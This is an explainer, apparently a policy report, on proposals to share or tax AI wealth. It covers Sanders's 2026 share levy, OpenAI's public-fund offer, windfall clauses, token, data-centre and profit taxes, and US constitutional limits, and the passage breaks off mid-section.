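Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It covers any company with more than $200 million in yearly revenue from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. OpenAI brings in that much in about two days. The levy would reach far beyond frontier developers, to companies such as Nvidia and firms that only rent out data centres.

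Each company would pay once, in newly issued shares. The bill sets the tax at whatever amount leaves the Treasury holding 50% of the shares immediately after payment. A company with 100 shares would therefore issue 100 more, and an investor who owned 10% of the company would end up with 5%. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, reads the bill the same way. Sanders's office describes this as a 50% tax on the companies' stock, which could also mean issuing new shares equal to half of those outstanding. Under that reading, the company would issue only 50 shares and the fund would own one third.

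The company would have to issue the shares in every class, including those with extra votes, even if its charter forbade it. For Anthropic, this would presumably mean issuing the government a special voting share identical to the founders'. A company that underpaid would have to hand over enough shares to bring the fund's stake up to 60%.

Companies that combine AI with other business would have 90 days to split. Google would have to put Gemini and its AI data centres in a separate company that shared no directors with the search business. Companies with other business also could not own shares in an AI company, so Amazon and Google would apparently have to give up their stakes in Anthropic. The deadline is unrealistic, since AT&T needed about two years to separate its local telephone companies after it had agreed to do so.

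Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would choose them from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, and could not work for one in the two years before their term or the five years after it. The commission would vote the fund's shares and place as many directors as it could on each company's board. Those directors could put workers' welfare, public safety, competition or the environment ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

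With exactly 50% of a company's shares, the fund could block a shareholder vote but would need at least one private shareholder's support to win one.

### What the fund could pay

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year. That is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans.

The $7 trillion figure implies that the covered companies have a total value of $14 trillion, ten times the valuation that OpenAI was seeking. Most of that value must therefore come from chipmakers and the AI businesses of the big cloud companies. The table shows how much less a fund would pay if it held only OpenAI and Anthropic, or took a smaller stake. It assumes that the two developers are worth $1.4 trillion each.

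| Holding | Value of the fund | 5% a year | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of every company in Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | $100 |
| 50% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $205 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $140 billion | $7 billion | $20 |

The fund would have trouble finding cash for payouts. The bill doesn't allow a payout that would require the fund to sell shares, so dividends are the obvious source. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Semafor (*Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*) that he expected no normal dividends from AI companies "for a very long time". A company pays dividends to all its shareholders, not just the fund. To give the fund a 5% return on its half of OpenAI at the July valuation, the company would have to pay out $43 billion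 a year, more than its expected revenue for 2026.

Even Alphabet and Nvidia, which are very profitable, paid dividends of less than 1% of their market value in 2025. If the fund's shares paid 1%, it would receive $70 billion a year, or about $205 a person. It could raise the rest by selling shares, which the bill doesn't forbid. If share prices rose by more than 5% a year, the fund could sell 5% of its shares annually and still grow in value.

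The bill authorises Congress to spend the 5% on direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a payment, because later Congresses would decide how to divide the money. According to an AFP report carried by TAG24, *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, the bill has virtually no chance of passing.

### OpenAI's offer and Trump's interest

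Altman raised the idea of government stakes with the administration in early 2025, according to Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary in *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies*. In April 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The company calls this and its other proposals "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

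In June Altman met Sanders and told him that he supported public ownership but not a 50% stake, according to Fortune (2026). By July Altman and his colleagues at OpenAI had suggested that each leading American developer put 5% of its shares into a fund like Alaska's, according to a *Financial Times* report carried by The Irish Times.

OpenAI's offer depends on its rivals joining in. This condition is reasonable, since a company that gave away shares alone would be less attractive to investors, but it also means OpenAI commits to little unless the others agree. Semafor reports that executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea, and CoinGape cites a Reuters source who said in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. OpenAI also stood to gain from making the offer, because officials had just delayed one of its models and it wanted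 better relations with Washington.

Trump publicly took up the idea on 5 June, telling reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public". He then promised to gather 12 or 15 executives "very shortly" to discuss "giving back something to the public". His officials disagreed about what to do with the shares. Semafor reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, while Lutnick at the Commerce Department preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Republican senators were doubtful, and Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming called the proposal a "head-scratcher".

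Very little came of Trump's remarks. A week later, Lutnick sent his export-control letter to Anthropic. The agreement Trump signed with developers in September covered safety controls but not shares. When *TIME* asked him that autumn whether he would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might".

The administration has shares in 41 companies, including the chipmaker Intel, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, but it is not known to own any part of a frontier developer. It got most of these stakes in exchange for money. Doing the same with frontier developers would be expensive, as Rinehart points out, and buying shares at the market price would give the public only future gains, not the wealth that already exists. Taking shares without payment would require an act of Congress and might still be unconstitutional.

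### Promises made in advance

A company can also promise to share its wealth before it has any. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI developers sign a binding commitment to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could explain them. They measured profits against the output of the whole world, and gave an illustrative schedule:

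- nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output
- 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%
- 20% on profits between 1% and 10%
- 50% on anything above that

World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company with yearly profits of $2.4 trillion, or 2% of world output, would donate about $250 billion, nearly all of it from the 20% band. Alphabet's 2025 profit of about $130 billion would have put it just inside the 1% band, and it would have owed around $100 million.

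The argument for signing early is that the promise costs a company almost nothing while such profits are unlikely, and wins it some goodwill. The promise also spreads the money across the world, whereas Sanders's fund would pay only Americans, although people everywhere wrote the text that the models learned from. However, once the profits arrive, a company has a strong incentive to escape the promise, and could shift them to an affiliate or persuade the beneficiaries to accept different terms. No frontier developer is known to have signed such a clause.

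OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. From 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, and anything above the cap belonged to the charity that controlled it. In the 2025 restructuring, when it needed far more capital, it replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, got its 26% stake and a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

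That is still the largest transfer of AI wealth to a public purpose so far. At the July valuation, 26% would be worth about $220 billion, though later share issues have probably reduced the percentage. But the public doesn't own the foundation, and nobody can claim a dividend from it. Its board decides how to spend the money, starting with $25 billion committed to health research and protection against AI's risks.

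Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The donations may do a lot of good, but the donors will choose the causes.

### Alaska and Norway

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built with oil money. According to the 2026 summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* from Sanders's office, the fund holds over $89 billion, which is about $120,000 per resident. The fund that Sanders proposes would hold about $20,000 per American. Alaska's dividend in 2025 was only $1,000. Paying out 5% of Alaska's fund would have given each resident about $6,000, but legislators spend most of what the fund contributes each year on public services.

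Congress could easily do the same, so Sanders's $1,000 looks more like a maximum than a forecast, though spending the money on schools or hospitals isn't necessarily worse than paying it out. The payments also affect Alaskan politics. Mike Dunleavy's predecessor as governor halved them in 2016, and Dunleavy won the office in 2018 after promising much larger ones.

Norway's fund, also built from oil, is worth more than $2 trillion. The government aims to spend about 3% of its value each year through the ordinary budget, rather than paying Norwegians directly. The fund invests only abroad, in thousands of companies, and according to TAG24 may not own more than 10% of any listed company. It already owns more than 1% of Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, so Norwegians have a small public stake in AI that required no special tax.

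Both funds turned wealth from one risky industry into a broad portfolio, while Sanders's fund would keep its shares in a single industry. A fund closer to Norway's would take AI shares, sell them gradually and invest the proceeds broadly. It would give up the voting power Sanders wants but protect the payouts much better.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute rejects the comparison for a different reason, which is that Alaska and Norway invested revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Sanders answers in the bill that AI is also a public resource because its value comes from humanity's books, code, art and conversations. This is a decent moral argument for sharing but a weak claim of ownership, because the writers and artists, many of them foreign, have a better claim to that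 work than the US Treasury does. Still, governments tax plenty of wealth they never owned, so the levy can be justified without the oil analogy.

### Founders, staff and new investment

A wealth tax paid in cash requires the government to decide what a private company is worth. A levy paid in shares avoids this problem because the government only has to count the shares. Under the bill, the Treasury would still have to value unlisted companies to calculate the payout, but a mistake would affect one year's spending and would not change any company's tax bill.

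Deciding which companies count as AI companies is harder. A company with $199 million in AI revenue would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half of the company. A start-up would therefore have a strong incentive to stop growing or sell abroad before it reached the threshold. Congress could reduce this incentive with a higher threshold and a rate that rose gradually.

The levy would also fall on people who played no part in the boom. An early investor in Anthropic could lose half their stake and still be very rich, but a pension fund that bought shares in November's listing would lose half of what it had just paid. Staff paid partly in shares would be in a similar position. At 5%, the loss would be no worse than in a bad week on the stock market.

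New investment is the bigger worry, because the tax isn't really one-time. After the first payment, a company would have to give the fund one new share for every share it issued to anyone else, including employees. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion, the fund owns half, and new investors put in $20 billion. The company is then worth $220 billion, and the fund must own half, or $110 billion. The fund has gained $10 billion without paying anything, at the expense of the earlier private shareholders.

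In effect, the government would take half of all new share capital from companies that need enormous amounts of it. The companies would probably borrow more and build less. Congress could fix this by letting the fund's percentage shrink when a company raises money, as other shareholders' percentages do.

Critics also expect companies to leave, according to The Center Square. Under the bill, a company that moves abroad would still count as American if its old shareholders own more than half of it, or if its managers and much of its business stay in the United States. This rule would keep OpenAI and Anthropic covered fairly well, but it could not stop founders from starting new AI companies in London or Singapore.

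### A government that owns what it regulates

A government with shares in AI companies gains when they grow. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that even 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which gives officials a financial reason to help. DeHaven compares such a government to a referee with a stake in the teams. The government buys from these companies, investigates them and can prosecute them. A safety order that delayed a model could cut the value of the public's shares the same day.

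One reply to the concern about conflicts of interest is that the US government already gains when companies do well, because it takes 21% of their profits in tax. But that conflict is milder than one in which voters receive a yearly cheque that shrinks when a regulator acts. Norway offers a better reply, because the state owns about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor while a separate agency regulates safety on its platforms. This has worked reasonably well, in a country where ministers rarely use regulators to punish opponents.

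In the United States, the opposite danger of political interference may be just as serious. The American Action Forum warns that directors would fear government retribution and that suppliers would compete for the White House's favour. If Trump's appointees had controlled half the votes in Anthropic in February, he could have pressed the company over military use much more easily. The limits on the commission would help, but in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss similarly protected members of other agencies while their lawsuits continued.

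The American Action Forum also objects that the same fund would have directors on the boards of competing companies. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating the companies, but directors with identical goals might coordinate them without being told to. Non-voting shares would remove most of these problems, but they would also remove the power to slow the companies down.

### When share prices fall

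Sanders's office argues that if AI companies lose value, the companies will bear the losses, not the government. This is right in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares, but people relying on the payout would receive less. The government's holding in Intel fell from as much as $61 billion to about $41 billion in a sell-off, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. A similar fall of a third in the AI shares would cut the $1,030 payment to about $690.

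If AI companies prospered by replacing workers, payouts would rise as wages fell, which is the situation the proposals are mainly meant for. But a collapse of the AI boom would shrink payouts just as the companies were laying people off. Alaska softens swings in its fund's value by basing each year's withdrawal on the fund's average value over five years. Sanders's bill averages over only the twelve months of the current year, so a crash would reduce people's payments almost at once.

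## Proposals to tax AI use, profits and capital

Most plans for sharing AI wealth would collect cash rather than shares. Their backers worry about government revenue as well as inequality, because governments get most of their money from taxing work. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reports that the US government will collect about $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes in 2026 but only $404 billion in corporate taxes. Payroll taxes and income taxes on wages together make up about three-quarters of federal revenue, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026).

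In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a Brookings Institution paper, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) calculate how much tax a government could raise from labour as AI takes over work. Brookings discloses in its introduction to the paper that Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. The most a government could raise, as a share of the economy's output, is s / (1 + εs), where s is the share of output that goes to workers and ε measures how sharply people cut their hours as taxes take more of their pay. The table uses ε = 0.5, a common assumption.

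| Workers' share of output | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue at that rate, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 75% | 50% |
| One-third | 86% | 29% |
| One-tenth | 95% | 10% |

American governments now collect about 25% of output in all taxes combined. If workers' share of output fell to a third, a tax on their pay would need a rate of 75% to raise as much. Their share hasn't begun to fall like that. Workers have received around 70% of net income since 1940, according to Muresianu's *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, an article for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours low and simple taxes.

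A smaller share of a much bigger economy could also still be a lot of money. Gordon and Patel's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* describes a study by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner in which AI improved the federal budget in every scenario. AI cut the debt expected in 30 years by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP, though debt still rose from 101% of GDP today to at least 126%. But the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit concerned with AI's economic effects, is more pessimistic, with a worst case of a 15% fall in rich countries' tax revenue, Bloomberg Government reports.

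The main proposals differ in who sends the money to the government and who ends up poorer.

| Tax | Prominent backers | Who pays first | Who would probably bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or AI revenue | Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Tom Steyer, a billionaire who ran for governor of California | Developers | Their customers, mostly businesses, then those businesses' customers |
| Data centres | Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner (Democrats) | Data-centre operators | Developers and other cloud customers |
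| Automated labour | Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft | Employers | Employers' customers and shareholders |
| Excess profits | Senator Mark Kelly (Democrat) | Very profitable companies | Mostly their shareholders |
| Capital gains and corporate income | OpenAI, among others | Investors and companies | Mostly shareholders, partly workers |
| Consumption | Tax Foundation, Korinek and Lockwood | Businesses that sell to the public | Everyone, in proportion to spending |

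### Token taxes

Language models read and write text in units called tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. Developers already count tokens to bill business customers, who pay per million. A government could therefore tax tokens at a fixed amount per million or at a percentage of their price.

Steyer proposed "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data processed by Big Tech", according to Gizmodo's *This California Billionaire Wants to Tax AI Tokens*. If the unit is a token, the fraction would have to be extremely small, because even a tenth of a cent per token comes to $1,000 per million tokens, far more than developers charge. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens, with exemptions for open-source models and those that run on people's own devices, Digital Today reports.

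A fixed charge per token becomes a heavier tax as token prices fall. Suppose Congress sets it at $0.10 per million tokens when the price is $1, which makes it a 10% tax. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If the price fell that fast, it would be under 8 cents a year later, and the same $0.10 would be a 130% tax. This is the worst case, because some of the fall in cost comes from models that need fewer tokens for the same job, which also reduces the tax. The federal petrol tax has the opposite problem. Congress fixed it at 18.4 cents a gallon in 1993, and inflation has since cut its value by more than half.

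A percentage tax doesn't have this problem because it stays in proportion to the price as prices fall. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Amodei suggested a 3% tax on the revenue from using models and conceded that it was against his economic interest. But officials would have to decide how much of a company's revenue comes from AI. That is easy for Anthropic but hard for Google, which puts Gemini's answers at the top of a search page and earns its money from the advertisements.

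Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, combined the two methods in a bill he introduced in August 2026. A company would owe 2% of the market value of the tokens it processed or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever was higher (PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*). Casar told the *New York Times* that this stops companies from "gaming the system by rapidly changing the definition of a token" (TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*). A company with $10 billion in AI revenue would owe $300 million under the revenue measure. It would owe more under the token measure only if its tokens were worth over $15 billion, which could happen if it answered many questions for free.

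For open-weight models, the bill would tax the company that uses the model, but only if it does so to reduce its wage costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Tax inspectors would have to find out why a company had hired fewer people, and few companies would tell them voluntarily.

Developers would send the tax to the Treasury, but their customers would probably pay most of it through higher prices. All the large developers would face the same tax, so each could raise prices without losing many customers to the others. Most of these customers are businesses, which would pass on some of the cost. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg Government that consumers would ultimately pay and called the tax regressive.

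A 3% tax on AI revenue would raise modest sums for now. OpenAI expects $35 billion in revenue for 2026, and 3% of that is about $1 billion, or $3 per American. Replacing 1% of federal payroll taxes with a 3% tax would require $600 billion in yearly AI revenue across the industry.

### How profits escape tax

A revenue tax would raise money even from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable, according to Ramzanali. A company can also owe no income tax while its ordinary business makes money. The table shows a two-year example for a hypothetical developer, in billions of dollars.

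| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50 | 75 |
| Running costs | 40 | 45 |
| Investment, deducted at once | 30 | 5 |
| Result for tax purposes | −20 | 25 |
| Loss brought forward | 0 | 20 |
| Taxable profit | 0 | 5 |
| Tax at 21% | 0 | 1.05 |

In the first year the developer earns $10 billion more than its running costs. But since 2025 American law has again let companies deduct the full cost of equipment, such as chips and servers, in the year they start using it. This rule is called bonus depreciation or full expensing. Deducting the $30 billion turns the developer's profit into a $20 billion loss for tax purposes. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would deduct only $6 billion that year, have $4 billion in taxable profit and owe $840 million.

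The developer can then carry the loss forward and deduct it from later profits. US law lets old losses cancel up to 80% of a year's taxable profit. In the second year, that is $20 billion of the developer's $25 billion profit, so it pays tax on $5 billion. If it had kept investing $30 billion a year, it would again have owed nothing.

This isn't necessarily a loophole, because over the two years the developer took in $125 billion, spent $120 billion and paid tax on the $5 billion difference. Economists often like immediate deductions because the tax then falls only on returns above what investors need to make a project worthwhile. But Korinek and Lockwood warn that a company can end up with a subsidy if it also deducts the interest on money it borrowed for the investment.

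Richer companies gain straight away because they have other profits to deduct from. If Alphabet spends $30 billion on servers, deducting it all now saves $6.3 billion in tax. Spreading the deduction over five years would save the same total at $1.26 billion a year, so the advantage of getting the money sooner is worth about $570 million at 5% interest. But a company that invests more every year can keep putting off the tax. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a left-leaning think tank that Ramzanali cites, puts Alphabet's federal tax rate at 7.9%, Meta's at 3.6%, Microsoft's at 2.4% and Amazon's at 1.4%, against the official 21%. Some of the difference is tax they will pay later.

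Moving intellectual property abroad can reduce tax permanently. A developer sells the foreign rights to its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country such as Ireland, and the subsidiary receives the profits from foreign customers. Tax authorities require the parent to charge what an unrelated buyer would have paid, but nobody knows what rights to a technology that has barely begun to sell are worth. Facebook valued the rights it moved to Ireland in 2010 at about $6 billion, while the US tax authority valued them at about $20 billion. In 2025 a court chose a figure much closer to Facebook's.

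Congress has made it less rewarding for companies to shift profits to foreign subsidiaries by taxing some of those profits and offering a lower rate to companies that keep their intellectual property in the United States. The global minimum tax also limits profit shifting. But *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that without international cooperation, technology companies would use tax havens and creative transfers to escape most taxes on capital or AI.

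### Taxes on data centres and computing power

A data centre is harder to move than a patent. In August 2026 Wyden, who is due to chair the Senate's tax committee from January, proposed taxing the gross receipts of American data centres at a rate in the "low single digits". Gross receipts are total sales before costs, so even a low rate can take a large part of the profit. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, a Tax Foundation analysis by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, shows that a 4% tax could take 40% or even 200% of a company's net income. An operator with $100 in sales and $90 in costs would pay $4 of its $10 profit. One with $98 in costs would owe $4 on a $2 profit, and would have to raise prices or close.

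Warner's bill would instead stop AI data centres from using full expensing unless the buildings meet a high environmental standard. Lautz and colleagues estimate that this would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, nearly all of it by 2032. From 2034 it would lose money, because companies would by then be taking the deductions they had missed. They also expect the bill to shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run. A loss of 0.05% of American output would be about $16 billion a year, while the bill would raise an average of about $3 billion a year. If the true loss is near that limit, the lost output would exceed the revenue.

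Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, wants to tax large data centres one cent for every kilowatt-hour they use. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year. That would take 176 billion kilowatt-hours, which is the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate of what American data centres used in 2023, so the tax would probably raise more today.

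Cloud companies would pass much of these taxes on to the developers that rent from them. They could also build the next data centre in Canada or the Gulf, since neither Wyden nor Warner would tax data centres abroad. An American could then use a model running there without paying anything extra. A token tax avoids this if the government charges it where the customer is. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, recommends charging at the point of sale and outlines three-stage audits to check that companies report usage honestly.

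Gordon and Patel point out that a tax on only the computing used in training would discourage the work that makes models better and would raise less money each year as training became more efficient.

### Taxes on automated labour

Gates argues that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" and wants to tax robots as well as tokens. Michel's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* cites an estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo that American taxes take around 25% of what companies pay for labour and closer to 5% of the return on equipment and software.

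Suppose, at those rates, a company can pay $100 for a worker or $98 for software that does the same job. It chooses the software. But the worker would have kept $75 of the $100, while the software's makers keep about $93 of the $98. Without either tax, the worker could have done the job for $75, so the company would have had no reason to automate.

Michel disputes the estimate. Muresianu says the tax code doesn't favour automation at all, because companies have always deducted wages in full but have often had to wait years to deduct the cost of equipment. He leaves out the payroll and income taxes on the worker's pay, which cause most of the gap that Acemoglu and colleagues found. Investors also pay personal taxes on their returns, so the size of the gap depends on whose taxes you count. Few economists who have studied the question think the tax code treats labour and equipment exactly equally.

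A robot tax is an awkward way to close the gap, whatever its size, because it is hard to define what would be taxed. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked in the Bloomberg Government article, "What counts as one robot?" A company that replaces ten clerks with a chatbot has no machines to count. Ramzanali lists a tax on layoffs as another option, but a company could avoid it by not replacing people who leave. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, suggests fixing the payroll-tax imbalance, according to PYMNTS. This would not require defining a robot, but a government that cut payroll taxes would have to find the money elsewhere.

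### Excess profits and capital gains

Kelly's bill, introduced in September 2026, would tax the use of AI and impose a 50% tax on excess profits and a 5% tax on digital advertising revenue, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. The money would go to a fund to support American workers.

Economists like excess-profits taxes in principle because they fall on returns above what investors required, which economists call rents. If a company would have built a model for a 10% return and earned 60%, the government could in theory take much of the extra 50 percentage points without changing any decision. Korinek and Lockwood support taxing rents both now and in a future dominated by AI.

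It is hard to distinguish a rent from the reward for taking a risk. If ten start-ups each spend $10 billion, nine fail and the tenth earns $150 billion, the winner's $140 billion profit looks like a windfall. But the investors as a group spent $100 billion to get $150 billion. If the government takes half of the winner's profit, they are left with $80 billion, less than they put in, and next time they won't invest. The government could fix this by also covering half of the losers' $90 billion in losses, but legislatures would be reluctant to pay failed AI companies.

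OpenAI's proposals of April 2026 included higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income. The United States taxes a rise in the value of shares only when the owner sells. A founder who sells $1 billion of shares that cost almost nothing owes about $238 million in federal tax, but one who borrows $1 billion against the shares owes no tax on the loan. If the founder dies holding the shares, a rule called step-up in basis lets the heirs sell them without paying income tax on the gain up to the founder's death, although the estate tax may apply. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, an ITEP brief (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026), proposes taxing more of this wealth as it grows or when heirs receive it.

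Gordon and Patel think taxing capital income at the ordinary rates for wages would do more than any tax aimed at AI alone. In the study they describe, federal debt falls most when AI takes people's jobs and the gains go to the owners of capital. If those gains were taxed at wage rates, debt in 30 years would be a smaller share of GDP than it is now, which no current AI tax proposal would come close to achieving.

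Shareholders would bear most, but not all, of a higher corporate tax. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that companies respond by investing less, so their workers become less productive and earn less. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that workers bear about a quarter of the tax. Holtz-Eakin doubts that Congress would raise capital gains taxes, saying "We've been through that thicket a million times."

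### Consumption taxes, and when to tax AI directly

About 170 countries have a value-added tax (VAT), which businesses collect at each stage of production and consumers pay as part of the final price. The United States has only state and local sales taxes. Korinek and Lockwood think consumption taxes should become the main source of revenue if AI shrinks workers' share of income.

The two economists reason that a constant tax on spending reaches money from any source, including wages, inherited wealth and AI shares, without making it less worthwhile to save. They calculate that the rate would have to be about 37.5% to replace all American taxes. A consumption tax takes a larger share of income from poor people, because they spend nearly everything they earn. The usual remedy is to give everybody an equal payment. With a 10% tax and a $3,000 payment, a person who spends $20,000 a year gains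 $1,000, and one who spends $200,000 loses $17,000. Retired people would also lose, because they would pay tax when they spent savings that the government had already taxed as income.

On this theory, a token tax makes sense when it works like part of a VAT, charged on a person who pays for a chatbot at home but not on a business that uses AI to make something else. Taxing business use distorts production. If AI can do a job for $90 that otherwise costs $100, a 15% token tax raises the cost of using AI to $103.50, so the company keeps the old method. The economy wastes $10, and the government collects nothing. Steyer's campaign told Bloomberg Government that his tax would apply to "large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers", the reverse of what Korinek and Lockwood recommend.

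Steyer can reply that he wants to protect jobs as well as raise money. Korinek has argued elsewhere, with Joseph Stiglitz, that when it is costly to compensate people who lose their jobs, a government can do better by discouraging technology that replaces workers and encouraging technology that helps them. This works only until machines can do nearly everything more cheaply than workers. A particular harm, such as a data centre's pollution, can also justify a tax, whatever happens to jobs. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines taxes of this kind.

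Consumption taxes miss wealth that nobody spends. A few people may own most AI companies and reinvest nearly all the returns, or AI systems may come to control resources and use them for their own purposes. In either case, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing AI's capital directly, including computing power. They caution that taxing too much now would leave less capital to tax later. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax is about 4% of the capital, which equals the rate at which people prefer to have things now rather than a year later. It rises to about 11% with faster growth and different assumptions about people's preferences. The model is very simple, and its results are useful mainly for showing that the right tax could be moderate even if AI produced almost everything.

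### The sceptics' case

The Tax Foundation's main objection is that AI hasn't yet caused the predicted job losses. Bunn and Muresianu (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, say the tax code "doesn't need an apocalypse clause". Bray says that AI has so far made workers more productive rather than replacing them. Muresianu notes that unemployment, at 4.4%, was lower than in most of the 2010s, and compares an AI tax to taxing 19th-century railways to slow them down.

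ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) adds that automation lowers prices, which lets people buy more and creates new jobs. Earlier technologies had this effect, though it sometimes took decades. That history would be less reassuring if AI could also do the new jobs.

The evidence on jobs supports the sceptics for now, but it is a stronger reason to avoid a large tax today than to avoid preparing one. Casar's bill would start with low rates and raise them as unemployment rises. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, would collect a token tax now and hold the money for displaced workers until their needs are clearer (*Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*). Research by Jonathan Choi and Paul Connell also supports some flexibility. They find that any fixed policy is "unacceptably fragile", because nobody knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or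 help them (summarised in TaxProf Blog, *Choi & Connell*, 2026).

Unemployment is a crude trigger, however. It reached 10% in 2009 because of a banking crisis. Under Casar's bill, a similar crisis would raise taxes on AI during a recession that AI had not caused, unless the Treasury used its power to suspend the tax in a national emergency. AI could also do serious damage without triggering the increase, if the people it displaced took worse-paid jobs or retired early.

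## Which taxes each government could impose

Most of the proposed AI taxes exist only as bills or campaign promises. A government could impose one only if its constitution and treaties allowed it, its officials could collect the money, and enough politicians voted for it. The United States has the widest choice of taxes because most of the AI companies and their shareholders are there, but its constitution makes it hard to tax the value of shares.

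### What Congress may tax

The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) explained in *Moore v. United States* that the Constitution recognises two kinds of federal tax. Indirect taxes fall on activities or transactions and must be uniform across the country. Direct taxes fall on people or property, and Congress must apportion them, meaning divide them among the states by population. The Sixteenth Amendment, ratified in 1913, lets Congress tax income without apportionment.

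A tax on tokens, AI revenue or data centres' electricity would fall on an activity, so it should be lawful if the rate is uniform. Profits and gains from selling shares can be taxed as income. Most of the cash taxes are therefore probably lawful. A tax on the value of unsold shares is more doubtful, because a court might treat it as a direct tax on property.

Apportionment by population would make the rates of such a tax absurdly unequal. Suppose Congress wanted to raise $20 billion from AI shares in a country of two equally populous states. Each state would have to supply $10 billion. If the rich state's residents owned $1 trillion of the shares and the poor state's residents owned $20 billion, the tax rate would be 1% in the rich state and 50% in the poor one.

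The Court had the chance to decide in *Moore* whether this rule applies to unsold shares, but did not. Charles and Kathleen Moore owned part of an Indian company that had kept its profits instead of paying dividends. Under a one-time tax that Congress passed in 2017, they owed about $15,000 on their portion of those profits. They argued that a gain counts as income only once the taxpayer has received it, a requirement lawyers call realisation.

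Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of the nine justices, upheld the tax on narrow grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Declines to Decide Whether Sixteenth Amendment Requires “Realization”* (2024). He reasoned that the company had realised the income and that Congress could attribute it to the shareholders. He expressly left open whether Congress could tax wealth or rising asset values. The other four justices all wrote or joined opinions that income must be realised, so opponents of a tax on founders' unsold shares would have needed only one more vote for a majority. The title of the conservative Heritage Foundation's *After Moore v. U.S., Wealth Taxes Are Only Mostly Dead* sums up the position fairly well.

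The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress can avoid the problem by taxing gains only when they are realised. Congress could still impose some new taxes on AI fortunes. For example, it could treat a loan against shares as a partial sale because the owner receives cash, though a court would have to agree that borrowing counts as realisation.

### Whether Congress can collect a tax in shares

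The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz proposed a tax payable in shares before Senator Bernie Sanders introduced his 50% levy, and they regard his bill as their idea put into practice. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, they note that American governments already accept some taxes in property or labour. For example, some Massachusetts towns let people over 60 work off part of their property tax.

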